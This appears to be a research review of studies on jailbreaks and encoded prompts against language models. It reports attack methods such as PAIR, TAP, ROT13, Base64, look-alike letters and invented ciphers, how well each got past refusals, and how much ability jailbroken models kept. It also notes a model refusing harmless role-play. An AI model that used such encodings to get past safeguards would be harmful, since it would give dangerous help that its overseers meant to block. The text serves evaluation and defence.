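Their most careful comparison uses the safety training already in Claude 3.5 Haiku. GPT-4o reworded school maths problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking, and Claude refused 92.8% of them. Since odd wording could make a problem harder by itself, GPT-4o also reworded the problems to be about harmless but unlikely things, such as unicorns and potions. The researchers kept a harmful version only if the model solved the matching harmless one. This precaution was justified, because Llama's largest model solved 95.1% of the original problems but only 52.0% of the unicorn versions. Either the rewording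 had garbled some of them or the strange subject matter made them harder for the model. The jailbreaks PAIR and TAP got Claude to answer more than 99% of the harmful versions. The largest loss of accuracy from any jailbreak was 26%.

The tax did not shrink with size. Across the three Llama models it stayed about equally high for most methods.

### Losses on Claude models in 2026

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite on newer models. They applied 28 jailbreak methods, 19 of them ciphers, to harmless science questions and gave the altered questions to five Claude models. The questions came from five multiple-choice tests, mostly in biology.

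An attacker would try different ways of asking, so the researchers tried ten. Some ask for the answer straight away, some tell the model to reason first, and one tells it to decode the whole message before doing anything else. For each method, test and model, they kept the best accuracy of the ten. The relative loss is

relative loss = 1 − (best accuracy with the method / best accuracy without it)

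The plain questions also got ten tries, so the comparison is fair. Keeping the best try matters because no single way of asking did best in more than about 20% of cases. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, most often did best when it simply answered, while Opus 4.6, given as much time to think as it could use, most often did best when it decoded first.

This table gives accuracy in plain form and averaged over the 28 methods, with the relative loss that follows.

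| Test | Haiku 4.5, plain / altered | Loss | Opus 4.6 at maximum effort, plain / altered | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 64.6% / 39.1% | 39.5% | 92.4% / 87.3% | 5.5% |
| WMDP Bio (biosecurity knowledge) | 82.2% / 55.1% | 33.0% | 89.9% / 87.8% | 2.3% |
| VCT Text (virology) | 47.9% / 32.7% | 31.7% | 71.9% / 67.4% | 6.3% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7% / 37.5% | 30.2% | 66.7% / 66.7% | 0.0% |
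| CloningScenarios (planning DNA cloning) | 57.6% / 39.7% | 31.1% | 97.0% / 73.2% | 24.5% |
| Mean loss | | 33.1% | | 7.7% |

Most of Opus's remaining loss comes from one test, CloningScenarios, without which its mean loss would be about 3.5%. The 24.5% figure for that test is rough, because the scores are consistent with a set of only 33 questions, so each question would be worth about three points. Extra thinking helped overall, as Opus 4.6 lost about 11% without it.

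Haiku's losses are probably underestimates. On a four-option test like GPQA, a model that understood nothing would still get about 25% by guessing. For Haiku, that would be a loss of 61%, so its measured loss of 39.5% is nearly two-thirds of the way to blind guessing. In Zhu and colleagues' worked example, the answer options are also in plain text, and a model can sometimes pick a plausible option without having read the question. Both biases favour models that can't decode, so correcting them would widen the gap between Haiku and Opus.

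For ciphers, much of the accuracy gap seems to come from failure to understand the question. Zhu and colleagues examined transcripts from Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 on GPQA and found a correlation of 0.793 between decoding a question and answering it accurately. Opus 4.5 decoded several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. Stronger models are better at both science and decoding, which alone would produce some correlation, but failing to decode a question very likely lowers accuracy too.

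Methods that added more text also tended to lose more accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.69). How unusual the text was, measured by how badly Sonnet 4.5 predicted it, made no detectable difference. This makes it harder to explain these failures by an input's distance from the training data, at least if distance means how badly the model predicts the input. But with 28 methods, the test could have missed a modest effect.

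### When the model can read but reasons worse

Difficulty with decoding explains only part of the drop in accuracy. Averaged over all the Claude models, accuracy fell by 21.8% on GPQA and 12.0% on WMDP Bio. GPQA needs more reasoning. When questions were asked in plain form, reasoning before answering raised accuracy by 25 points on GPQA and by one point on WMDP Bio. For the three strongest models, accuracy generally fell more on tests that needed more reasoning. Haiku didn't show this pattern, presumably because it failed to decode the questions and so had nothing to reason about.

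Zhu and colleagues suggest that processing the altered form uses up capacity that the model needs for reasoning, but they acknowledge that they didn't test this. There are only five tests, and they also differ in length and subject. The questions in CloningScenarios, for instance, are so long that a typical method adds about 16,000 tokens.

The largest losses came in a preliminary test of agentic work, in which the model uses tools and hands parts of a long task to other agents. The researchers tested a "helpful-only" version of Opus 4.6, which lacks the usual refusal training, on open-ended biology tasks. By default, the agent decoded its instructions once and then worked in plain text, so the researchers told it to keep working in the cipher. The mean loss across nine methods, including four that weren't ciphers, was 40.0%, compared with 8% to 15% for the question-and-answer tests.

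The agent had evidently understood its cipher instructions, so this part of the loss came from the awkwardness of working in cipher. In earlier research that Zhu and colleagues cite, models likewise translated a cipher accurately but reasoned badly when they had to write in it. The size of the loss is uncertain because there were only 30 tasks per method, and the agent kept to the cipher in only 27.5% to 76.5% of its turns, depending on the method.

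### Why Llama and Claude gave different answers

Nikolić and colleagues (2025) found that larger models lost just as much accuracy, while Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that stronger models lost less. Both can be right, because the studies used different methods. Most of the methods in the 2026 study are ciphers, which a stronger model can learn to read. The largest losses in the 2025 study came from rewriting the question, and if the rewrite drops a number from a sum, even a more capable model can't recover it. Zhu and colleagues also used whichever of ten ways of asking worked best for each model, which helps models that can follow instructions to decode the question first.

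The Claude models differ in training as well as ability, and they all come from one company. The trend across them is strong evidence about recent Claude models given mostly ciphers, but weaker evidence about other companies' models.

### What accuracy leaves open

High accuracy in a cipher shows that the model can work in it, but not how the model would respond to a harmful request in the same cipher. Opus 4.6 might read such a request perfectly and refuse it every time. Zhu and colleagues measured the loss of ability separately from whether a method gets past refusal, so their 7.7% figure is compatible with any rate of harmful compliance.

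Accuracy on harmless questions helps researchers interpret safety results, since a low rate of harmful answers is little evidence of safety if the model can barely answer harmless questions in the same input form. Researchers have to measure accuracy and safety on the same model and in the same form, so some teach a model a new encoding and then test both in it.

The questions should also be about as hard to understand as the harmful requests. Answering a graduate science question written in a cipher is much harder than recognising that someone wants help with a crime. A model could fail such questions and still understand a harmful request in the same cipher well enough to refuse it, so poor accuracy on a hard test doesn't prove that the model failed to understand the request.

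A lower score on harmless questions might reflect refusals rather than lost ability. Souly and colleagues assume that a jailbreak can't affect a model's willingness to answer a harmless question, but in 2023 Claude refused one because of the role-play around it. If a newer model does the same with a biology question, the refusal is marked as a wrong answer and looks like lost ability. Ciphers probably cause this problem less than role-play does. Testing a version of the model without refusal training would show whether refusals lowered the score. Anthropic used such a version for its agentic test but not for its main results, and Nikolić and colleagues have asked developers to give outside researchers access to such versions.

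### Why lost ability is weak protection

GPT-4 sometimes gave much worse answers when people used ROT13 to get past its refusals. Developers would be unwise to count on the same effect in stronger models, partly because the average loss in answer quality has fallen.

The risk of misuse depends on how much ability a model retains. Under the 28 methods, Opus 4.6 at maximum effort was still more accurate on all five tests than Sonnet 4.5 was when answering plain questions. A developer can learn little from a percentage loss without knowing how capable the model was to begin with.

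Attackers can also choose their method, so they don't have to accept the average result. The stronger Claude models, for example, lost almost no performance with Base64 or Morse code. In 2024, Souly and colleagues kept the best of their methods for each request and got an average StrongREJECT score of 0.95 on GPT-4o. Few of the individual methods came close to that score.

The 40% loss in agentic work is the best evidence for the hopeful view that jailbroken models are less useful to attackers, since serious misuse may well involve long tasks. Yet ROT13 lowered the agent's score by only 1.7%, and the other methods were adapted from ones designed for single questions, so a determined attacker could improve them. No one has shown that losses on harmless biology carry over to dangerous work, though Zhu and colleagues assume they do. They advise developers not to rely on lost ability in a safety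 case, the written argument that a model is safe enough to release. They also advise developers not to assume that a jailbroken model is less useful to an attacker unless they have tested that model with that jailbreak method on that kind of task.

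## Altered spelling and encoding in five small models

In October 2026 Maddula sent altered harmful requests to small open models and tried to judge from each reply whether the model had understood the request. A language model wrote 300 requests in English, divided equally among six kinds of harm, such as cybercrime and harassment. A program then used fixed rules to convert each request into six other forms.

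Three of the forms look almost normal to a person. One adds emoji, one inserts invisible characters, and one swaps Latin letters for Cyrillic look-alikes. Another form replaces some letters with digits, and a hybrid combines digits, emoji and look-alike letters. The encoded form gives the request in Base64 with an instruction to decode it. Five models with 3 to 9 billion parameters each answered every version once, giving 10,500 replies in total.

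Each reply got one of four labels: harmful compliance, safe response, comprehension failure or indeterminate. The first two apply only if the model understood the request, and a safe response gives no usable help. Comprehension failure requires positive evidence of misreading, such as an answer to a different question or a statement that the text is illegible. Empty and garbled replies are indeterminate. These labels divide up much of what Wei and colleagues called "Unclear" in 2023. A fixed rule labelled empty replies and short refusals, and a large language model judged the rest.

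| Form (1,500 replies each) | Harmful compliance | Safe response | Comprehension failure | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 22.87% | 76.87% | 0.27% | 0.00% |
| Emoji | 20.27% | 79.60% | 0.13% | 0.00% |
| Invisible characters | 17.20% | 82.13% | 0.67% | 0.00% |
| Look-alike letters | 16.87% | 76.33% | 6.33% | 0.47% |
| Digits for letters | 2.40% | 60.40% | 36.47% | 0.73% |
| Hybrid | 2.40% | 62.40% | 34.47% | 0.73% |
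| Encoded | 0.13% | 32.93% | 65.60% | 1.33% |

The models understood requests almost as well when they contained emoji or invisible characters. When requests were encoded, the models often falsely claimed to have decoded them, as Mistral did when it gave its tomato sauce recipe. Gemma 3 4B responded to a request about making chemicals with plans for a pineapple-themed birthday party. Spelling words with digits led to more literal mistakes. For example, Mistral 7B read one respelled word as the dimensions of an image, 573 by 573 pixels.

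### The same replies under a two-way label

In Maddula's tests, the share of replies without harmful help rose from 77.1% in plain text to 99.9% in Base64, while the share of safe responses fell by more than half. If Maddula had recorded only whether each reply was harmful, encoding would have seemed to make the models safer. Counting everything except safe responses as a successful attack would give an attack success rate of 67% for the same Base64 replies.

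Published benchmarks have used two-way labels like this. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a set of 440 unsafe requests, counts nonsense replies as refusals. Under four encodings, measured compliance fell for seven of the eight models tested. Mistral 7B fell from 67% to 2% or less. GPT-4o, which was better at following complex instructions, rose from 30% to 42% and 46% under two of the encodings and fell to 10% and 0% under the other two. *SORRY-Bench* explains that most of the models couldn't understand or carry out the encoded requests.

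Maddula also tracked the 343 cases in which a model had complied with a harmful request in plain text. When the same models got the same requests in encoded form, they never complied, but only 34 replies were safe responses, while 299 were comprehension failures and ten were indeterminate. Labelling replies only as harmful or not harmful would count all 343 as improvements. When digits replaced letters, 242 cases became comprehension failures, 67 became safe responses and 26 stayed harmful. With emoji, by contrast, 278 stayed harmful, 65 became safe and none became comprehension failures.

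### How much depends on Mistral 7B

Mistral 7B produced 1,053 of the study's 1,232 harmful replies, or 85%. The pooled figures don't show how the other models differed from it and from one another.

| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmful, emoji | Harmful, invisible characters | Misread, digits | Misread, encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 12.0% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 3.0% | 16.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.3% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 16.0% | 96.3% |
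| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 37.0% | 27.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.3% | 1.3% | 1.7% | 42.0% | 91.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.0% | 98.7% | 82.3% | 84.3% | 96.7% |

Mistral accounted for 273 of the 343 traced cases, and at least 263 of those became comprehension failures in Base64. The tracing therefore mostly shows that a model with very little tendency to refuse couldn't read the encoding. It is much weaker evidence of how encoding affects a model with a strong safety disposition.

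The pooled figures also make emoji appear to have little effect on safety training, either good or bad. Without Mistral, the other four models' harmful compliance fell from 5.8% in plain text to 0.7% with emoji and 0.9% with invisible characters. The four models still understood the requests, so they were handling more of them safely. One likely reason is that both forms also turn the request into a question. The look-alike form doesn't, and the four models' harmful compliance with it was 6.4%, about the same as in plain text. *SORRY-Bench* likewise found that six of eight models complied somewhat less often when requests were phrased as questions. But Maddula changed several things at once in most forms and warns against attributing the results to any one of them.

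Pooling the models again distorts the estimate of how often a model complies once it has understood. Harmful replies as a share of all harmful and safe replies fall from 22.9% in plain text to 3.7% in the hybrid form. Much of this drop comes from a change in which models are counted rather than from greater caution, since Mistral misread 83% of the hybrid requests and most of its replies were therefore left out. Mistral complied with 36 (69%) of the 52 hybrid requests that the judge didn't think it had misread, and no other model gave a harmful reply to a hybrid request.

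### Refusing or misreading

A second language model agreed with the main judge's labels on 133 of 145 replies, and a human annotator agreed on 93 of 100 chosen at random. Many of those replies were easy to label. The annotator also checked 25 replies that the main judge had labelled either safe or comprehension failure, all to requests in the digit, encoded or hybrid forms, and agreed on only 15.

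This is the most important distinction for the study to get right. Across the whole audit, the annotator checked 29 replies labelled as comprehension failures in those three forms and confirmed 19. Six of the others were safe responses, two were indeterminate and two were harmful, so the study may overstate comprehension failure. If the same share of all 2,048 replies with that label in these forms were harmful, that would add about 140 harmful replies to the 74 counted. Two harmful replies are too few for a firm estimate, but the near-zero harm rates are less certain than they look.

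The rubric always counts short refusals as safe, which creates an error in the other direction. Llama 3.1 8B got the safe label for at least 217 of its 300 encoded replies. But *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) leaves this model out of a Base64 test because it can't decode Base64. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, also found that Llama 3.1 8B and three other models of similar size couldn't read Base64.

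Most of those 217 replies were probably blind refusals. Relabeling them all as comprehension failures would raise that label's share of encoded replies from 66% to 80%. The human auditors couldn't catch the problem because they also accepted short refusals as safe. With a comprehension test that needs no reply, such as the one Bin Safi used for Arabic and Hindi requests in Latin letters, researchers don't have to guess what a refusal means.

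Technical settings can also produce a low harm rate. Maddula tried a sixth model, gpt-oss-20b, which returned empty replies to all 300 encoded requests, so its harmful compliance on them was 0%. When Maddula re-ran 46 prompts without a limit on output length, including 22 that had drawn empty replies, every reply contained text. The main results exclude this model. At least four of the five remaining models ran in compressed 4-bit versions, which may have made altered text harder for them to read, and three had instructions to keep replies to 75 words, so comparisons between the models are rough.

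### Harmless requests in the same form

Maddula sent no matched harmless requests, so the study can't show whether a model that turned down an altered request was reacting to the harm or to the strange text. Zhang and colleagues ran that comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, a version of Mistral 7B and two other models. They used 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar topics, and measured the "harm gap":

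harm gap = refusal rate on harmful requests − refusal rate on harmless requests

In plain text, Llama refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. With look-alike letters, it refused 99% of both. Qwen 2.5 7B refused 91% of the harmful requests written this way, but only 30% of the harmless ones. A test that used only harmful requests with look-alike letters would rank Llama slightly above Qwen, although only Qwen's refusals depended on what the request was for.

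The judge in this study counted replies as refusals even when they merely repeated the request or had nothing to do with it. Two other language models checked a sample of the refusals and put 63% and 49% of them in those categories. Mistral, for example, couldn't decode any requests written in a bold mathematical alphabet, but the judge scored it as refusing all of them, both harmful and harmless.

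However, inability to read the look-alike text doesn't explain Llama's zero gap, because all four models could usually decode it when Zhang and colleagues asked them to. The researchers then kept the message that announced an encoding but left the request itself in ordinary letters. Llama still refused 83% of the harmless requests, so most of the damage to Llama came from the announcement. For Qwen, the announcement made almost no difference, and the altered letters caused the damage.

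That may be why look-alike letters seem much milder in Maddula's results, where no message announced them. Llama 3.1 8B misread only 1.3% of those requests. Mistral gave harmful help on 59% of them, while the Mistral version in the other study supposedly refused 91%. The two studies also used different requests and labels, so the announcement may explain only part of the difference.

Testing on harmless requests can also reveal improvements. Tülu 3 8B is an open model whose developers released versions from several stages of its training. Between the first and last of these versions, the refusal rate on harmful requests written in look-alike letters fell only from 99% to 94%, while the rate on harmless requests written the same way fell from 79% to 48%. The model had become considerably better at telling the two apart, but a test with only harmful requests would have shown no improvement,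 or even a slight decline.

### Asking models to decrypt

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, tested decoding directly by giving five larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, encrypted text and asking for the original. Some texts were harmless, some were harmful instructions, and some were the openings of harmful answers. They scored decoding skill by comparing the output with the original, and treated the drop in that score from harmless to harmful text as a measure of refusal.

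In their view, a model should decrypt a harmful instruction, since decrypting a question is different from answering it, but should not decrypt text that is itself a harmful answer. Claude came closer to the reverse, with a rate of exact decryption 25 percentage points lower for harmful instructions than for harmless text, and 20 points lower for harmful answers. GPT-4o's rate fell by only 6 points for the instructions and hardly at all for the answers. The "answers" were short opening lines that would give a criminal little help, so this is a weak test of whether a model would write out something dangerous.

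A drop in accuracy can also have causes other than refusal. The harmless texts, such as quotations, health advice and news headlines, were not chosen to match the harmful ones and may have been easier to decrypt. BLEU helps distinguish refusals from small decryption errors because it measures how many words and short phrases two texts share. A refusal should score close to zero, while a decryption with one wrong word should still score well. Claude's BLEU score fell by 17 points on harmful instructions, which is consistent with a fair number of refusals.

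GPT-4o's results look different. In one set of tests, where the prompt included a reminder to behave responsibly, it exactly decrypted 88% of harmless texts in a Caesar cipher (a simple letter cipher) and 72% of harmful instructions. But its BLEU scores, which measure overlap with the correct text, were 97% and 96%. If refusals explained the 16-point gap, the second BLEU score would be much lower, so nearly all of the gap must come from small errors. In Morse code, it did better on harmful instructions (91%) than on harmless texts (85%). Maskey and colleagues give "boom" in place of "bomb" as an example of a model suppressing harmful content, but it could just as well be a decoding error, because models made similar substitutions in harmless text, such as "patience" for "patients".

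The same study compared safeguards around GPT-4o. Llama Guard, a smaller model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, made little difference when it saw only the encrypted Caesar text. When it could also read GPT-4o's decrypted reply, exact decryption of harmful instructions fell to 7%, while that of harmless texts stayed at 91%. A cruder filter blocked any input that looked statistically unlike normal text. With this filter, the rates were 6% for harmful instructions and only 10% for harmless texts, so testing only harmful texts would have made the two filters look equally good.

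## Teaching models an invented encoding, then testing skill and safety in it

In September 2026, Li, Sovrano and colleagues, in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, invented a form of writing, taught it to models and tested them in it. This avoided the usual guesswork about what a model had seen in pretraining. If a model that has just learned the form can answer ordinary questions in it, then inability to read is a poor explanation for how it responds to harmful requests.

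The encoding uses a fixed rule to swap each letter for another and leaves numerals unchanged. Software can reverse it exactly, and a reader who knows the rule can decode it without guessing. Because the swaps are arbitrary, the models are unlikely to have seen text in this encoding before.

Models learned the encoding either through fine-tuning, which changes their weights, or from examples in the prompt, which doesn't. Most of the examples were ordinary questions with answers, but in the main tests one in ten was a harmful request with a harmful answer, which affects how much the results can show.

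### Four measurements

The study takes two measurements of skill and two of harm, which the paper calls utility and alignment failure.

| | Original input (plain English) | Transformed input (new form) |
|---|---|---|
| Utility: share of test questions answered correctly | U_o | U_t |
| Alignment failure: share of harmful requests answered harmfully | A_o | A_t |

The skill questions came from MMLU, ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice school science) and GSM8K (school maths problems). The harmful requests came from AdvBench, a standard set. Each test had 100 items. Software turned replies back into plain English, and two language models then graded the replies to harmful requests from 1 to 5. A reply counted as harmful only if both models gave it at least 3.

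Li and colleagues compare changes in exam accuracy and harmful compliance because a point on one measure isn't equivalent to a point on the other. They use "alignment–utility asymmetry" for cases where U_t stays fairly close to U_o while A_t rises far above A_o.

Their results for GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that learned by fine-tuning, show all four quantities before and after.

| GPT-4.1 mini | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K | Harmful replies |
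|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before, plain English | 79.3% | 90.7% | 85.7% | 0.0% |
| Before, new form | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| After, plain English | 62.7% | 89.0% | 83.0% | 13.3% |
| After, new form | 53.0% | 90.0% | 88.0% | 74.3% |

GPT-4.1 mini's zeros on the multiple-choice tests before training are lower than guessing would give, presumably because of the scoring. For fine-tuned models, an answer counts only if the model first restates the question in plain English. GPT-4.1 mini hadn't learned to do that, so its zeros may understate how much it could read.

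After training, the model could read the encoding, and it gave harmful replies to about three-quarters of the harmful requests. A human annotator checked 100 of its replies and agreed with the automatic label on 96, so labeling errors don't explain this result.

GPT-4.1 mini's training included harmful requests answered in the new form. These differed from the test requests but came from the same collection of 520, so some of the 74.3% is the model doing what it had just been trained to do. The training also seems to have affected its behavior in plain English, where harmful replies rose from none to 13.3%.

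### Open models and two exceptions

Four open models went through similar training, with the same share of harmful examples. Each cell gives the result in plain English, then in the new form.

| Model after training | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 8B | 35.0% / 37.0% | 57.3% / 72.3% | 63.3% / 64.3% | 3.7% / 67.7% |
| Gemma 7B | 36.7% / 28.0% | 78.7% / 65.0% | 54.7% / 55.3% | 18.7% / 69.7% |
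| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.7% / 40.0% | 75.0% / 68.3% | 75.0% / 4.7% | 3.7% / 67.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 32.3% / 29.0% | 75.0% / 68.7% | 52.7% / 54.0% | 80.3% / 78.0% |

Mistral can't show the asymmetry because it complied with most harmful requests in any form. Qwen nearly lost the ability to do school maths in the new form, yet it gave harmful replies to two-thirds of the harmful requests. Anyone who checked comprehension only with the maths test would have concluded that Qwen couldn't read the form.

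Comparing the two forms only after training can also hide losses that affect both. Llama's ARC score in plain English fell from 84.3% before training to 57.3% afterwards, so its 72.3% in the new form is above its plain English score after training but below the one before.

The pattern also appears in larger models. Llama3 70B gave harmful replies 2% of the time in plain English and 63% of the time in the new form. For Gemma 4 31B, the rate rose from 11% to 67%, though both models' skill scores differed by at most four points between forms. With two other substitution rules, Llama3 8B gave harmful replies 73.3% and 66.7% of the time.

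### Training without harmful examples

In the most informative run, Llama3 8B learned the new form from harmless examples alone. Its skill was about the same in both forms (on MMLU, for instance, it scored 41.7% in the new form and 42.3% in plain English), but it gave harmful replies to 40.3% of harmful requests in the new form, compared with 1.7% in plain English. Adding harmful examples raised the rate in the new form to 61.3% when they made up 5% of the training data and 79.7% when they made up 20%.

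The 40.3% figure is less certain than it looks. When Li and colleagues sorted the replies from one harmless-only run, 41% complied, 10% refused and 49% were "unclear". Some of the unclear replies may be misreadings. Li and colleagues rule out a breakdown in understanding because they found no decoding failures, but a reply can decode into fluent English and still answer the wrong question. The safest claim is that, among replies that clearly complied or refused, about four in five complied.

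Some of the compliant replies are also of poor quality. One published Llama reply, to a request for a script for manipulating people, describes a platform about a person who is about to explore an attack. The reply is evidently not a refusal, but nobody could use it. Human annotators checked the labels for GPT-4.1 mini, whose replies were more coherent, and they may not agree with the labels as often for Llama.

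The gap also shrinks on a harder test, in which conversations approach a harmful goal over three turns. On this test, the Llama models with harmless-only training failed 15.3% of the time in the new form and 12.7% in plain English. This suggests that the size of the effect depends heavily on how the request is presented.

### Learning from the prompt alone

Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet learned the encoding from about 10,000 tokens of examples in the prompt. The table shows their rates of harmful replies in plain English and in the new encoding.

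| Model | One example in ten harmful | All examples harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.3% / 43.0% | 1% / 11% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.0% / 12.0% | 0% / 28% |

Most of Gemini's rise came with the harmful examples, so 11% is the better estimate of what the new form does by itself. Claude, by contrast, did worse when every example was harmless. The harmful examples may have made it more cautious, but the study doesn't test that.

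Both models could use the form. With harmless examples, Gemini scored 83% on MMLU in the new form, 99% on ARC and 96% on GSM8K, all within six points of its plain-English scores. Claude scored 93% on ARC and 90% on GSM8K, but its MMLU score fell from 90% to 59%. Li and colleagues say that Claude often held back or asked for clarification instead of choosing an option. That fits its high scores on the other two tests, but they don't give a count of such replies, so misreading could still explain some of the drop.

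Refusals in the new form are unusually good evidence that a model understood the request. In the test with some harmful examples, Claude refused 79 of 100 harmful requests in the new form and Gemini refused 42. Gemini's published refusals, once decoded, repeat what the user asked for, so Gemini wasn't refusing without understanding the request.

GPT-5.3 Instant, an OpenAI model, is harder to interpret. It complied with one of 100 requests and refused 70 in plain English, dropping the new form. The paper reports no skill scores for it, so we can't tell whether it would have responded the same way to a harmless question, such as one about geography. Two later Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, returned empty messages marked as refusals. The study attributes these to filtering by the provider and excludes them. If included, these models would have looked like GPT-4.1 mini before training, showing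 no harm and no skill, but for a different reason.

### Noise as a dose-response test

A dose-response test increases a suspected cause in steps and checks whether the effect changes with it. Here the dose is the amount of random damage to the encoded text. If harmful compliance depends on understanding, it should fall as the damage makes the text harder to read.

Li and colleagues ran this on versions of Llama3 8B that had seen some harmful examples. They used three kinds of damage. Deletion removes characters, substitution replaces them with wrong ones, and insertion adds stray ones. The table gives results in the new form for deletion, then insertion.

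| Noise level | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28.0% / 35.0% | 59.7% / 59.7% | 62.0% / 60.3% | 64.3% / 65.7% |
| 10% | 19.0% / 16.7% | 34.0% / 32.7% | 52.3% / 55.0% | 54.3% / 66.7% |
| 15% | 7.0% / 11.0% | 14.0% / 14.3% | 41.0% / 35.0% | 52.0% / 58.0% |
| 20% | 2.3% / 1.7% | 5.0% / 3.0% | 18.7% / 10.0% | 18.0% / 60.7% |
| 30% | 0.0% / 0.7% | 0.7% / 1.0% | 2.0% / 0.3% | 5.7% / 45.0% |
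| 40% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.7% | 1.3% / 0.0% | 0.7% / 36.0% |

Under deletion, skill and harmful replies fall together, as the understanding account predicts, and both nearly disappear at the highest level. Substitution gives much the same result, with harmful replies falling from 64.0% to 0.7%.

Even here, the rate of harmful replies matches skill only loosely. At 15% deletion the model got only 7% of MMLU questions right but gave harmful replies to 52% of harmful requests. The rate of harmful replies follows the maths score much more closely, perhaps because maths problems keep their numerals and the model can work with a rough reading of the rest. A model can therefore appear to keep giving harmful replies after it stops understanding the input, depending on which benchmark a researcher picks.

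With insertion, the rate of harmful replies no longer tracks skill. At noise levels of 20% and above, skill nearly disappears, but between 36% and 61% of replies are still harmful. Taken at face value, these figures mean that a model that understood almost nothing gave harmful help on about half the requests.

### What benchmark accuracy misses

The model understood more than its benchmark scores suggest. Human auditors read its replies at 30% insertion noise to 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless requests on similar topics. They judged 44% of the replies to harmful requests at least partly relevant, close to the automatic harm rate of 45%. For harmless requests, they judged 40% at least partly relevant, of which 28% followed the instruction coherently. The same model scored 1% or less on the three benchmarks.

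Stray letters leave all the original letters in place and in order, so a reader can often still get the gist. The gist is enough to write an article on a topic, but a multiple-choice question may depend on a single word. This explanation, from Li and colleagues, is convincing. The restating rule probably adds to the effect, since it gives no credit for lucky guesses.

The audit also lets us roughly apply the formula for harmful compliance. If, judging by the harmless replies, the model understood about 40% of requests at this noise level, and it gave harmful help on about 45%, it was complying with nearly everything it understood. This is not very surprising after training on harmful examples.

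In another experiment on Llama3 8B, the researchers measured reading and answering separately. When they switched off the fine-tuned changes in the last quarter of the model's layers, the model still restated 74.3% of the questions successfully, down from 85.3%, but its accuracy in the new form fell from 57.0% to 36.0%. Switching off the changes in the first quarter cut restating to 2.3% and accuracy in the new form to zero, but left plain-English accuracy intact. A low score could therefore come from damage to either reading or answering, and only the restating test can distinguish the two.

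A model can also score well without having learned the encoding. In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) swapped part of a model's vocabulary for unrelated words. In one version, each word always got the same replacement, so a model could in principle work out the rule from examples. In the other, the replacements were random and impossible to undo. Gemma 2 9B classified product reviews as positive or negative with 85.0% accuracy in the first version and 80.8% in the second. Guessing would give about 50%, so most of its success came from words that had not been swapped. Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.3% and 64.7%.

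That second version is a useful control because it shows how well a model can do when it can't read the altered words. An invented form that changes every letter leaves much less to guess from, and requiring the model to restate each question further guards against guessing. When Li and colleagues dropped that requirement, Llama's MMLU score in the new form rose from 41.7% to 48.7%, which suggests that some answers came from an incomplete reading. The prompt-taught models never had to restate their questions, but according to the study, only 14% to 20% of the words in their decoded replies also appeared in the request, so they weren't simply copying.

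### Matched harmless requests

Li and colleagues wrote a harmless version of each of the 100 AdvBench requests, keeping its subject, approximate length and structure. For example, a request for an article on trafficking endangered species became a request for one on protecting them. People then judged whether each reply fulfilled the request.

| Model | Harmless requests fulfilled, plain / new form | Harmful replies, plain / new form |
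|---|---|---|
| Llama3 8B | 91.7% / 87.3% | 3.7% / 67.7% |
| Gemma 7B | 89.3% / 85.0% | 18.7% / 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.3% / 83.7% | 3.7% / 67.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 99.0% / 98.3% | 13.3% / 74.3% |

This addresses most of the concern that exam questions are harder or easier to read than harmful requests. It also explains how Qwen could follow 83.7% of instructions in the new encoding while getting 4.7% of maths problems right. However, these models were all trained on harmful examples. The paper gives no matched harmless results for the Llama model trained without them, where the comparison would have helped most because half the replies were unclear.

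The main skill and harm tests also differed in that models restated the skill questions in plain English but not the harmful requests. This mismatch didn't create the safety gap, because when neither test included restating, the harmless-only Llama still gave 41.3% harmful replies in the invented encoding and 2.0% in plain English. When both tests included it, the rate in the encoding fell to 14.3%, which suggests that the model could often read the request and would refuse it after restating it in English.

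### Whether the teaching itself weakens safety

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when all the examples are harmless and in ordinary English. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on everyday instructions, training only a small set of added weights, as the asymmetry study did with its open models. The rate of harmful replies fell from 6.2% to 2.4% after 100 examples, then rose to 44.8% after 5,000. When they trained all the weights, 100 examples raised the rate to 75.4%.

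So Llama's 40.3% harmful rate in the invented form might have nothing to do with the form. Li and colleagues reply that the same model's rate stayed at 1.7% in plain English, where general damage should also have shown. When they added example refusals in plain English to the training, the harmful rate in the invented form fell only from 40.3% to 38.3%. Adding the same refusals written in the invented form cut it to 8.3%, with little effect on the skill scores.

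This is good evidence against general damage, particularly because general damage is easy to repair. Guo and colleagues needed only 50 refusal examples to restore refusals in models that had been through 5,000 harmless ones. If Llama had merely forgotten how to refuse, a reminder in English ought to have helped more. (The skill tests can't show whether the new-form refusals also made the model turn away harmless requests on sensitive topics, as multilingual safety training did in the tests by Neuwinger and colleagues.)

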